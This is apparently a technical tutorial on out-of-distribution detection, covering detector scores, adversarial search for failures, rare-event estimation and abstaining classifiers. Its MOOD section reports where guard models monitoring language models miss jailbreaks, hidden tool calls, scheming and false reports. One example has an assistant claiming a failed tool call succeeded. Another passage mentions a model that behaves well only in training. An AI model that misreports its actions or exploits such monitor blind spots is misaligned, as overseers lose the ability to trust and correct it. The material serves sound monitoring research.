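A gradual decline in the average can hide small regions where the network fails almost every time. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) look for such regions in OOD detectors. They start with a generator, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. In one version, five numbers control how far to rotate, shift, scale and shear a given picture. In another, four numbers control its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In a third, 64 numbers go into StyleGAN2, an image-generating network they trained on the OOD test set to produce new images of the same kind.

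They then define an adversarial distribution over z, which gives more probability to images that the detector wrongly scores as familiar. With the score S used earlier, where high means familiar, it is

p(z) = exp(S(g(z)) / T) / Z

Here T is a temperature, which sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yoon and colleagues sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

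1. Start from some z and compute the score of its image.
2. Change z by a small random amount and compute the new score.
3. Accept the change if the score rises. If it falls by Δ, accept the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).
4. Repeat, and keep the highest-scoring image found along the way.

Because the search sometimes accepts a lower score, it can leave a minor peak and find a higher one elsewhere. At T = 1, the setting used, it accepts a drop of one standard deviation about 37% of the time. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on a detector that the tester can only query.

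The researchers applied this method to detectors that treat CIFAR-10 as familiar and photographs of house numbers as OOD. Six detectors had an AUROC above 99% on the ordinary test images. The search lowered all six, by very different amounts:

| Images | Lowest AUROC of the six | Highest AUROC of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary house numbers | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Worst rotation, shift, scale and shear | 67.5% | 94.0% |
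| Worst brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | 48.4% | 99.2% |
| Worst newly generated house numbers | 16.9% | 89.3% |

The search produced an image of a house number that one of these detectors scored as more familiar than any of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The detector that performed best on generated house numbers dropped to 48.4% on generated faces. Some failures had a recognisable pattern that a developer can use. For example, a detector based on distances between features confidently accepted images with a lot of pink or cyan.

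Three detectors trained to handle small changes to individual pixels had AUROCs between 94% and 99% on ordinary house numbers, but only 57% to 75% after the worst rotation, shift, scale and shear. Passing one kind of search is therefore weak evidence about another. The lower percentages compare the worst image from each search with ordinary familiar images, so they are not failure rates for natural inputs.

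The computing time depends mainly on the detector. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each, or ten million images, for each pair of detector and generator. At the speeds they report for one graphics processor, scoring that many images takes about half an hour with the fastest detectors and three days with the slowest. A person should also check the images found, since a failure counts only if the image is still clearly OOD.

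### Estimating rates too low to sample

A search finds failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Random testing can estimate the failure rate only if that rate is not far below 1/n, where n is the number of tests. If the rate is far below 1/n, the tests will almost always find no failures, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

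Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compared ways to estimate such rates in small transformer language models with one, two and four layers. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score as the possible next token. The rare event was one chosen token getting the highest score. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is independent of the others.

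The researchers found the true rates by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each distribution. They selected 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, which is too few for random testing to find most of these rare outputs even once.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change:

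Pr(event) = E_q[ (p(x) / q(x)) · 1(x causes the event) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution, and the last factor is 1 if x causes the event and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails on exactly those inputs that contain a certain word, which occurs in one input in a million. The tester can sample from a version of the distribution in which half of all inputs contain the word. Each failure then counts as 0.000002 instead of 1, and the average is one in a million, which is the true failure rate.

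One of the two importance sampling methods uses gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens separately at each position. The other changes one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can also find tokens that work only in combination. Wu and Hilton adapted this second method from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

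Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or raw scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event, so it doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. The better of the two versions splits each recorded activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and calculates the share that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

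Both importance sampling methods beat both versions of activation extrapolation, though the results varied considerably between input distributions. The method that adjusts each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the top score and the target token's score, was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling methods might have done better.

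Importance sampling returns zero if it never finds an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this basic weakness with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

Estimates of zero also complicate the comparison between methods, because Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody knows the true rates in real use. They propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

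Another proposed estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for instance, could become six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. It works on activations, so it doesn't have to find a text that causes the event, but its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations.

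Which estimator is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When under- and overestimates are about equally harmful, the new method beat the earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much more harmful, the earlier method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes underestimates more, with a penalty of about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the earlier method may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic failures.

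These results all come from very small models and single-token outputs, and a developer could block such outputs with a filter. The failures that cause concern in practice usually involve long outputs or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton note that the event can be anything a program can check, including whether another model classifies a piece of code as buggy, but they did not test such cases.

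### How training choices change the map

A map describes one trained network, and a new training recipe can make it obsolete even if the architecture and data stay the same. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different data augmentation, training schedules and other choices.

Accuracy on familiar images was a poor guide to OOD detection. Among networks with accuracy up to that of the original recipe, 76.19%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to show that accuracy itself does much harm, but a developer has no reason to expect a more accurate classifier to be better at detection. Some training recipes clearly reduced detection performance. MixUp and CutMix, which combine training images, compress the network's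 features and narrow the range of its top raw scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the network or the detector alone. The share rose to 33% when the researchers left out the near-OOD test sets, on which all detectors struggled. Several leading detectors did best, or nearly best, on the original recipe, which is probably the one their designers used. Krumpl and colleagues therefore consider published rankings fairly reliable for standard networks. For heavily customised networks, they recommend either detectors that use feature distances or statistics, or a separate evaluation.

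Their results also give a reason to split the familiar images into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. Using the highest class probability as the score separated correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the AUROC was only 67.7% for misclassified images. A single overall figure would hide this difference. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, scored 89.7% on both comparisons. The study covers only one architecture in depth, though a preliminary test with vision transformers gave similar results.

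### Why language models are harder to map

Nobody can state a large language model's training distribution exactly. Developers combine text from many sources and then train the model further on selected examples. They often release neither collection, so outsiders have no training sample to give the discriminator.

Even with a sample, the discriminator score would be hard to interpret. A set of Spanish legal questions is easy to tell apart from a general collection of text, even if the model was trained on a lot of Spanish law. This white-horse problem affects almost any set of prompts on a single topic. A tester can instead measure unfamiliarity by the probability the model assigns to a text, but that measure depends on the behaviour it is supposed to help explain.

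Wu and Hilton avoid the problem by defining the input distribution themselves, but their inputs are mostly meaningless strings of words. They also discuss a model that checks whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. To detect such a model, they suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small, and estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. Current methods are far from able to do this for a large model.

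*how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a method that needs no training data. The method changes an input slightly and uses cosine similarity to measure how much the direction of a middle layer's activations changes. A large change suggests a familiar input, and a small change suggests an unfamiliar one. The reasoning is that a network has to discard information, for example in its ReLU units, and that training preserves finer distinctions among the kinds of input the network needs to tell apart.

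The evidence for this is thin. One reader objected that four example images were too few to judge the method, and that activations could change quickly in some familiar regions and slowly in others. The post's author reports that someone else reproduced the effect in language models, but gives no error rates. The method also needs a threshold, and setting it sensibly requires at least a few inputs known to be familiar. For now, the method is better suited to exploring a model than to deciding which inputs to refuse.

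### What a map supports

A developer can use a map to make claims about the regions they sampled. If the animal classifier labels 62% of 1,000 randomly chosen drawings correctly, its accuracy on drawings from that source is probably between 59% and 65%. The developer can also estimate the average failure rate from the map, if they state which distribution the average covers.

Testing sampled inputs does not limit how badly the network can behave on the inputs between them. The house numbers that defeated nearly perfect detectors were often rotated or recoloured versions of images those detectors had handled well. A search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out either. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm would eventually explore every region its generator can reach, but 2,000 steps may not be enough, and the generator covers only some of the possible images.

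A low failure rate does not protect a network from someone who searches for failures. Importance sampling must find a failure to give an estimate above zero, so a correct estimate of one in a billion also shows that about 65,000 model calls can be enough to find a failing input.

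## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and refusing them

Once a developer has mapped a network's behaviour, the easiest way to make it safer on unfamiliar inputs is to keep the trained network and add an OOD detector that triggers a fallback. Detectors measure different things, and each works only if what it measures differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. As before, a high score means the input looks familiar.

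### Scores from the classifier's output

The baseline score of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

Using a network's confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that the network is less confident about them than about familiar ones, though its confidence can still be high. The digit classifier that was 91% confident on average about random noise was usually even more confident about digits, so the score still separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. The score did worse on text that resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and got an AUROC of 75% for posts on five other topics. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper articles, the AUROC on blog text was only 61%.

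The softmax loses some information, because adding the same number to every raw score leaves the percentages unchanged. The energy score, proposed by Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level of the raw scores zᵢ:

S(x) = T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

Here T is a temperature, usually 1, and the energy is the negative of this number. At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest raw score minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

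For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs because it raises the raw score of the correct class. But the training loss depends only on the softmax percentages, so it doesn't directly determine the overall level of the raw scores. A developer should therefore check whether training has this effect in each network.

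A more recent variant, LogitGap, measures how far the largest raw score exceeds the others on average. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* after observing that familiar images tend to have a higher top score and lower remaining scores than unfamiliar ones. They leave out the lowest scores, which belong to irrelevant classes and mostly add noise. They also prove that LogitGap lets through no more OOD inputs than the softmax score, but the proof requires a softmax temperature above 2(K − 1) for K classes. For 1,000 classes, that is above 1,998, while an ordinary softmax uses 1, so the case for LogitGap rests on experiments.

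*Position* argues that using supervised classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs addresses the wrong question and that there is no simple fix, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to recognise anything else as unfamiliar.

### Distances between features

Other detectors use the features φ(x), the list of numbers that a classifier's last layer receives. The Mahalanobis detector works as follows:

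1. Compute the mean μ_c of the features of each class c in the training data.
2. Compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class means, averaged over all classes.
3. Measure the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class mean, in units of that spread.

S(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a feature typically varies by 2 units within a class. An input 4 units from the mean then has a distance of (4/2)² = 4. If the feature typically varies by half a unit, the same input has a distance of (4/0.5)² = 64.

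The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same shape for every class. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate both assumptions. They compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet. The more accurate classifier (87.1%) had an FPR95 of 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for the other (84.5%). In the more accurate classifier, feature vectors varied in length far more than the assumptions allow, and images with short vectors scored as familiar whether or not they were.

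Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before step 1. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and the best model reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO. An older variant designed for near-OOD inputs, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, also divide each feature vector by its length, which gives z. They then measure the distance from z to the features of every training example and use the k-th smallest:

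S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50. The system has to store the features of the whole training set, but modern search software can find the neighbours within milliseconds. The method still assumes that unfamiliar inputs have features far from those of the training data, so it will miss a deer whose features lie among those of the horses.

Sun and colleagues compared four of these scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives the FPR95 for three of their five OOD sets and the average over all five. The Mahalanobis detector is the original version, without normalised features.

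| Score | House numbers | LSUN scenes | Places365 scenes | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.7% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 10.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 67.7% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0% | 18.5% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

The energy score and Mahalanobis distance have almost the same average, but Mahalanobis distance rejected most images of house numbers and missed most images of scenes, while the energy score did better on scenes. The average is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector if the developer knows which kinds of unfamiliar input to expect.

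### Perplexity and ensembles

For text, the usual score is based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a sequence of n tokens:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A detector treats text with high perplexity as unfamiliar, so S(x) is the negative of the perplexity. This works if unusual text contains many improbable tokens. In a 200-token text where every token has a probability of 1/4, lowering the probability of five tokens to 1/1,000 raises the perplexity only from 4 to about 4.6.

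An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* explains why it can serve as a detector: away from the training data, the networks tend to make different confident predictions. Averaging the predictions of M networks lowers the confidence wherever they disagree:

S(x) = maxᵢ (1/M) Σₘ pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾(x)

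Suppose three animal classifiers are given an image of a car, and one assigns 96% probability to "horse", one to "dog" and one to "cat". The highest average probability is then about 32%. If all three assign 96% to "horse", the average stays at 96% and the ensemble fails to flag the car as unfamiliar. The method therefore depends on the networks making different mistakes. It also multiplies memory and computing time by the number of networks, which can make it impractical for large models.

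### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold τ without any unfamiliar inputs:

1. Set aside familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector.
2. Compute the score of each one.
3. Decide what share α of familiar inputs the system can afford to refuse.
4. Place τ so that this share of the scores falls below it.

With 1,000 held-out photographs and α = 5%, the threshold τ lies between the 50th and 51st lowest scores. Training examples are unsuitable for setting τ because they look too familiar to the detector. For example, in nearest-neighbour detection, every training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

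A small α requires a lot of held-out data. If 20 of 2,000 held-out inputs fall below the threshold, the true refusal rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. The estimate applies only to new inputs from the same source, and it does not measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will stop.

### Recent results on photographs

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, using images that nobody had altered to fool the detectors. The table shows the lowest FPR95 any detector reached on each OOD set.

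| OOD set | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB hard (classes similar to ImageNet's) | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because the best detector differs from set to set, and a developer has to choose one before seeing the unfamiliar inputs. But some older OOD sets contain images of ImageNet classes, so correctly accepting those images counts as an error.

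Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of mislabelled images from ImageNet. An earlier project had checked all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators re-examine these images, using reverse image search and comparisons with similar classes. In 655 cases, the annotators agreed on a specific object outside the 1,000 classes. One was a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet.

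These images are unusually hard to detect because people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes. The training images went through a similar labelling process, so the classifiers may have learned some of the same mistakes. Larger networks helped only a little. The best detector on a ResNet50 let through 80.2% of the images, and the best detector on a network with about 260 times as many parameters let through 64.4%.

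Models trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, can compare an image with written class names, so a developer can add names of things outside the familiar classes and refuse images that match those names better than the familiar ones. When a language model supplied about 19,600 names of things similar to the ImageNet classes, the best image-text model had an FPR95 of 51.3%. With the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test set instead, the FPR95 fell to 6.0%. No developer would have that list in advance, but the result shows that the model's features contain the information needed to recognise these objects. The objection in *Position* therefore applies best to classifiers trained only on their own classes.

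*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which also adds names to an image-text model, shows the same gap between near and far OOD. With ImageNet as the familiar set, its AUROC was 96.7% for textures (far) and 84.2% for NINCO (near). A badly constructed test set can also make near-OOD results look better or worse than they should. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes benchmarks that label one class as OOD but leave it in the data used to fit the detector, so the score partly reflects this contamination.

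The best detector also depends on the network. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on ResNet-50 networks. SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activations, did best overall, but its average rank was only about 5. GRAM had an average rank of 6.5 but was more consistent.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A network can make mistakes on familiar inputs and still get an unfamiliar one right, such as a drawing of a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* therefore argues that developers should judge a safeguard by how many incorrect predictions it discards rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs.

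Detecting unfamiliar images and avoiding wrong answers can favour different scores. Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well three detectors separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar images. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 84.8%, nearest neighbours 63.2% and GRAM 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. GRAM's insensitivity to errors is useful for deciding whether an image is new, but a system that must also avoid wrong answers about familiar images needs to add a confidence score.

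### The MOOD benchmark for language models

A language model generates text rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, and either its input or its output can cause a failure. Many developers therefore add a guard model, a second model that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that the conversation is unsafe. A guard model can miss failures unlike those in its training data. An OOD detector might catch some of them by flagging unusual conversations.

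This is hard to test because developers train existing guard models on huge safety datasets, which they often don't publish. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of this training data and used them as tests. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

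The researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as the training data. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged. In the main experiments, the guard was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. They added two OOD detectors to it:

- The Mahalanobis detector fits a single Gaussian to the guard model's activations at the last token of safe training conversations.
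- The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations.

The combined score is S_guard + λ · S_OOD, and here a high score counts against a conversation. The weight λ is the largest that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. This choice requires no examples of the held-out failures.

| Held-out failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
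|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tool calls | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming, with a hidden harmful plan in the model's reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Subtle attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average reported in the paper | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

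The reported averages include an eighth test set containing the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, on which all three monitors had a recall of about 91%. For the seven held-out failures alone, average recall is 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. Excluding the eighth set makes the improvement from adding the detectors slightly larger but lowers all three averages.

Feng and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of their scores. Its reported average was 37.1%, slightly below a single guard's. They found that the five models' outputs were highly correlated, so the ensemble lacked the disagreement that makes ensembles useful. They also asked instruction-tuned models to rate how safe a conversation was, or how certain the models were about it. Used alone, these ratings did poorly, averaging 18.2% and 10.3%, partly because the models sometimes gave safe conversations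 bad ratings, which forced the threshold to an extreme value.

The benefit of OOD detection depends on the false-alarm rate. At a 2% false-alarm rate, adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, recall rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%. The appendix with these figures lists slightly lower recall at 1% for the combined monitors than the main results do, so small differences in recall are uncertain.

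The effect of model size is also mixed. With Qwen2.5, another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard combined with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard alone (36.7% against 36.0%). With Gemma 2, the same combination performed worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. The researchers suspect that the largest model needed different training settings.

### Why the monitors missed insecure code and false reports

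In one test conversation, a user asks for a music playlist. The tool for creating it returns an error, but the assistant says it created the playlist. Each part of the conversation looks ordinary, and the failure is that the assistant's claim contradicts the error. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data succeeded and were labelled "safe", so the guard model learned to treat tool calls in general as safe.

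Perplexity doesn't help much because only a few tokens are surprising, and averaging over the conversation hides them. Flattery is easier to detect this way, since exaggerated praise affects many of the assistant's words.

Insecure code is a different kind of failure from the harmful advice in the training data. A typical example is a program that works but inserts user input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker alter the command. Neither the question nor the style of the answer suggests harm, and recognising the flaw requires knowledge of computer security. The guard may have learned some of this knowledge from its training on general text, but its safety training never taught it that such a flaw makes a conversation unsafe.

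When the researchers plotted a guard model's internal activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, while insecure code and conversations with tool calls lay further from it. Adding the Mahalanobis detector brought the largest relative gains on these failures, but recall remained below 10%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter during training. The way the scores are added may also keep recall low, because a guard's high confidence that a conversation is safe can outweigh a large Mahalanobis distance.

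### Training on more varied failures

A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises to the rest. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on the original data plus six of the seven held-out failures, then measured its recall on the seventh. They repeated this for each failure.

Some of the failures resemble each other, so a guard might improve because its training included one similar failure, rather than because the training was varied. To check this, the researchers also trained separate guards, each with only one additional failure. They counted the conversations that at least one of these guards flagged, excluding the guard trained on the failure being tested. If a single guard trained on all six failures does better than the separate guards combined, variety probably helped.

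| Held-out failure | Original guard | Any of six separate guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False reports about tool calls | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

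Varied training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but made little or no difference elsewhere. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on it alone. But their comparison probably understates its benefit. Each of the six separate guards wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single guard flags only 1%.

The single guard's average recall on the held-out failures was about 52%, compared with 39% for the original guard with both OOD detectors. If a developer can collect examples of more kinds of failure, training on them may help more than adding a detector. But even with more varied training, the guard missed almost all insecure code, and with Qwen2.5 32B its recall on hidden tool calls rose only from 0.0% to 0.5%.

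### The cost in false alarms

An OOD detector also flags unusual but harmless conversations. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the guard model's training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector added.

After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector, the rate fell to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. This correction needs little data, but 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%. Someone also has to notice each harmless group that the detector flags, check that it is harmless and collect examples. The experiment covered only one language, and a real service would also encounter new file formats, dialects and topics.

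Even familiar conversations produce many false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are bad. With a recall of 45.7%, the monitor flags about 46 of the bad conversations and misses the other 54. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one in 220 flagged conversations is bad. At two minutes each, a person would need about 335 hours to review them all.

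The guard model alone would find about 39 of the bad conversations with the same number of false alarms. Adding the two OOD detectors finds seven more without giving the reviewers more work, as long as the harmless conversations resemble the training data. If 1% of the harmless conversations were in a language absent from the training data, and the monitor flagged nearly all of these, the number of false alarms would almost double.

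At these rates, blocking every flagged conversation would mean refusing about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 46 bad ones. Sending flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor would be much more practical, because that monitor would have to read only about 1% of the traffic.

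## Training a cautious fallback

When an OOD detector misses an unfamiliar input, the network processes it like any other. A developer can reduce the resulting risk by training the network itself to give cautious outputs on unfamiliar inputs. One way is to choose a loss for which the optimal constant solution (OCS) is a safe action, since the network's outputs tend to drift towards the OCS on such inputs.

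### Rewards that make abstaining the default

Kang and colleagues let a network abstain and set a reward for each outcome: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the best guess is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−4) = 5p − 4

This is above zero only if p is above 80%. In general, if a wrong answer carries a penalty of c, answering has a positive expected value only when p is above c/(1 + c). A developer who wants answers only above 99% confidence would set the penalty at 99.

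The network predicts the reward for each action instead of class probabilities. With ten animal classes, it outputs eleven numbers, one for each label and one for abstaining, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, so the OCS is the average reward of each action over the training data. If the classes are balanced, always answering "horse" is right 10% of the time and earns 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5 on average. Every other label also averages −3.5, and abstaining always earns 0, so a network that reverts to these averages abstains.

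An ordinary classifier has no such default, even if it has an output for abstaining. Naming the correct class is always the best action on the training images, so abstaining is never a target and its share in the OCS is zero.

The reward network can abstain before it has fully reverted to the OCS. Suppose it predicts a reward of +1 for "horse" on a clear photograph of a horse, and this prediction falls linearly towards −3.5 as the image becomes less recognisable. The prediction drops below zero 22% of the way there. This helps because networks often stop well short of the OCS. Hein and colleagues measured average top probabilities of 74% to 80% on unfamiliar image collections. Taken at face value, these correspond to expected rewards between −0.3 and 0. A reward network with equivalent predictions would probably abstain on many of the images and still answer many others.

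Kang and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10 with added noise and blur, on household objects in different visual styles, and on two datasets with new subtypes of familiar classes. They compared the reward network with an ordinary classifier and an "oracle", a classifier whose confidence they had corrected using the unfamiliar test data and which abstained below the best possible threshold. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images, but only the reward network and the oracle abstained more often as the images became less familiar. On those less familiar images, the reward network beat the ordinary classifier by much more than it trailed the oracle.

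The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, though, because it had no confidence threshold. A developer could make it abstain whenever its top probability is below 80%, and the experiment doesn't show whether the reward network would do better than that. Kang and colleagues write that their method is probably not as good as the best existing ones. They wanted to show that the choice of loss affects what a network does on unfamiliar inputs.

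The design also depends on the training data. If more than 80% of the training photographs showed dogs, always answering "dog" would earn more than abstaining, so the network would default to "dog". Records of past decisions cause a similar problem because they contain only the rewards of actions that someone took. If those records come from a system that was right 95% of the time, the average reward for answering is 5 · 0.95 − 4 = 0.75, so a network that reverts to this average will answer rather than abstain. The developer would have to add examples of wrong answers and their penalties to make abstaining the default again.

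Even with suitable data, some inputs do not cause reversion, as the age estimator's response to impulse noise showed. Kang and colleagues cannot yet say which properties of an input determine when and how far a model reverts. They tested only single decisions and left multi-step tasks to later work.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

A developer who doesn't want to depend on reversion can show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and specify the output for them. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, uses images from an extra collection, called outliers. It trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these images:

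loss = E_in[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E_out[ −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) ]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy for a familiar image x with correct class y. The second term applies to an outlier x′, where K is the number of classes and λ sets the term's weight. With ten classes, the second term is smallest, at about 2.3 before weighting, when the model gives every class a probability of 10%. If the model gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the term rises to about 4.2.

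Hein and colleagues proposed a similar method, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), that needs no extra data collection because it uses noise as the outliers. The second term of its loss is the logarithm of the highest class probability on noise, so training lowers the probability of whichever class the network favours. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the results and stretching the brightness to the full range. Half of the images in each training batch were noise.

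The table compares a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way with an ordinary one. Confidence is the average of each classifier's top probability, which is also the detector score.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, CEDA | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, CEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the same kind | 82.5% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 78.3% | 14.6% |
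| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 66.7% | 68.0% |
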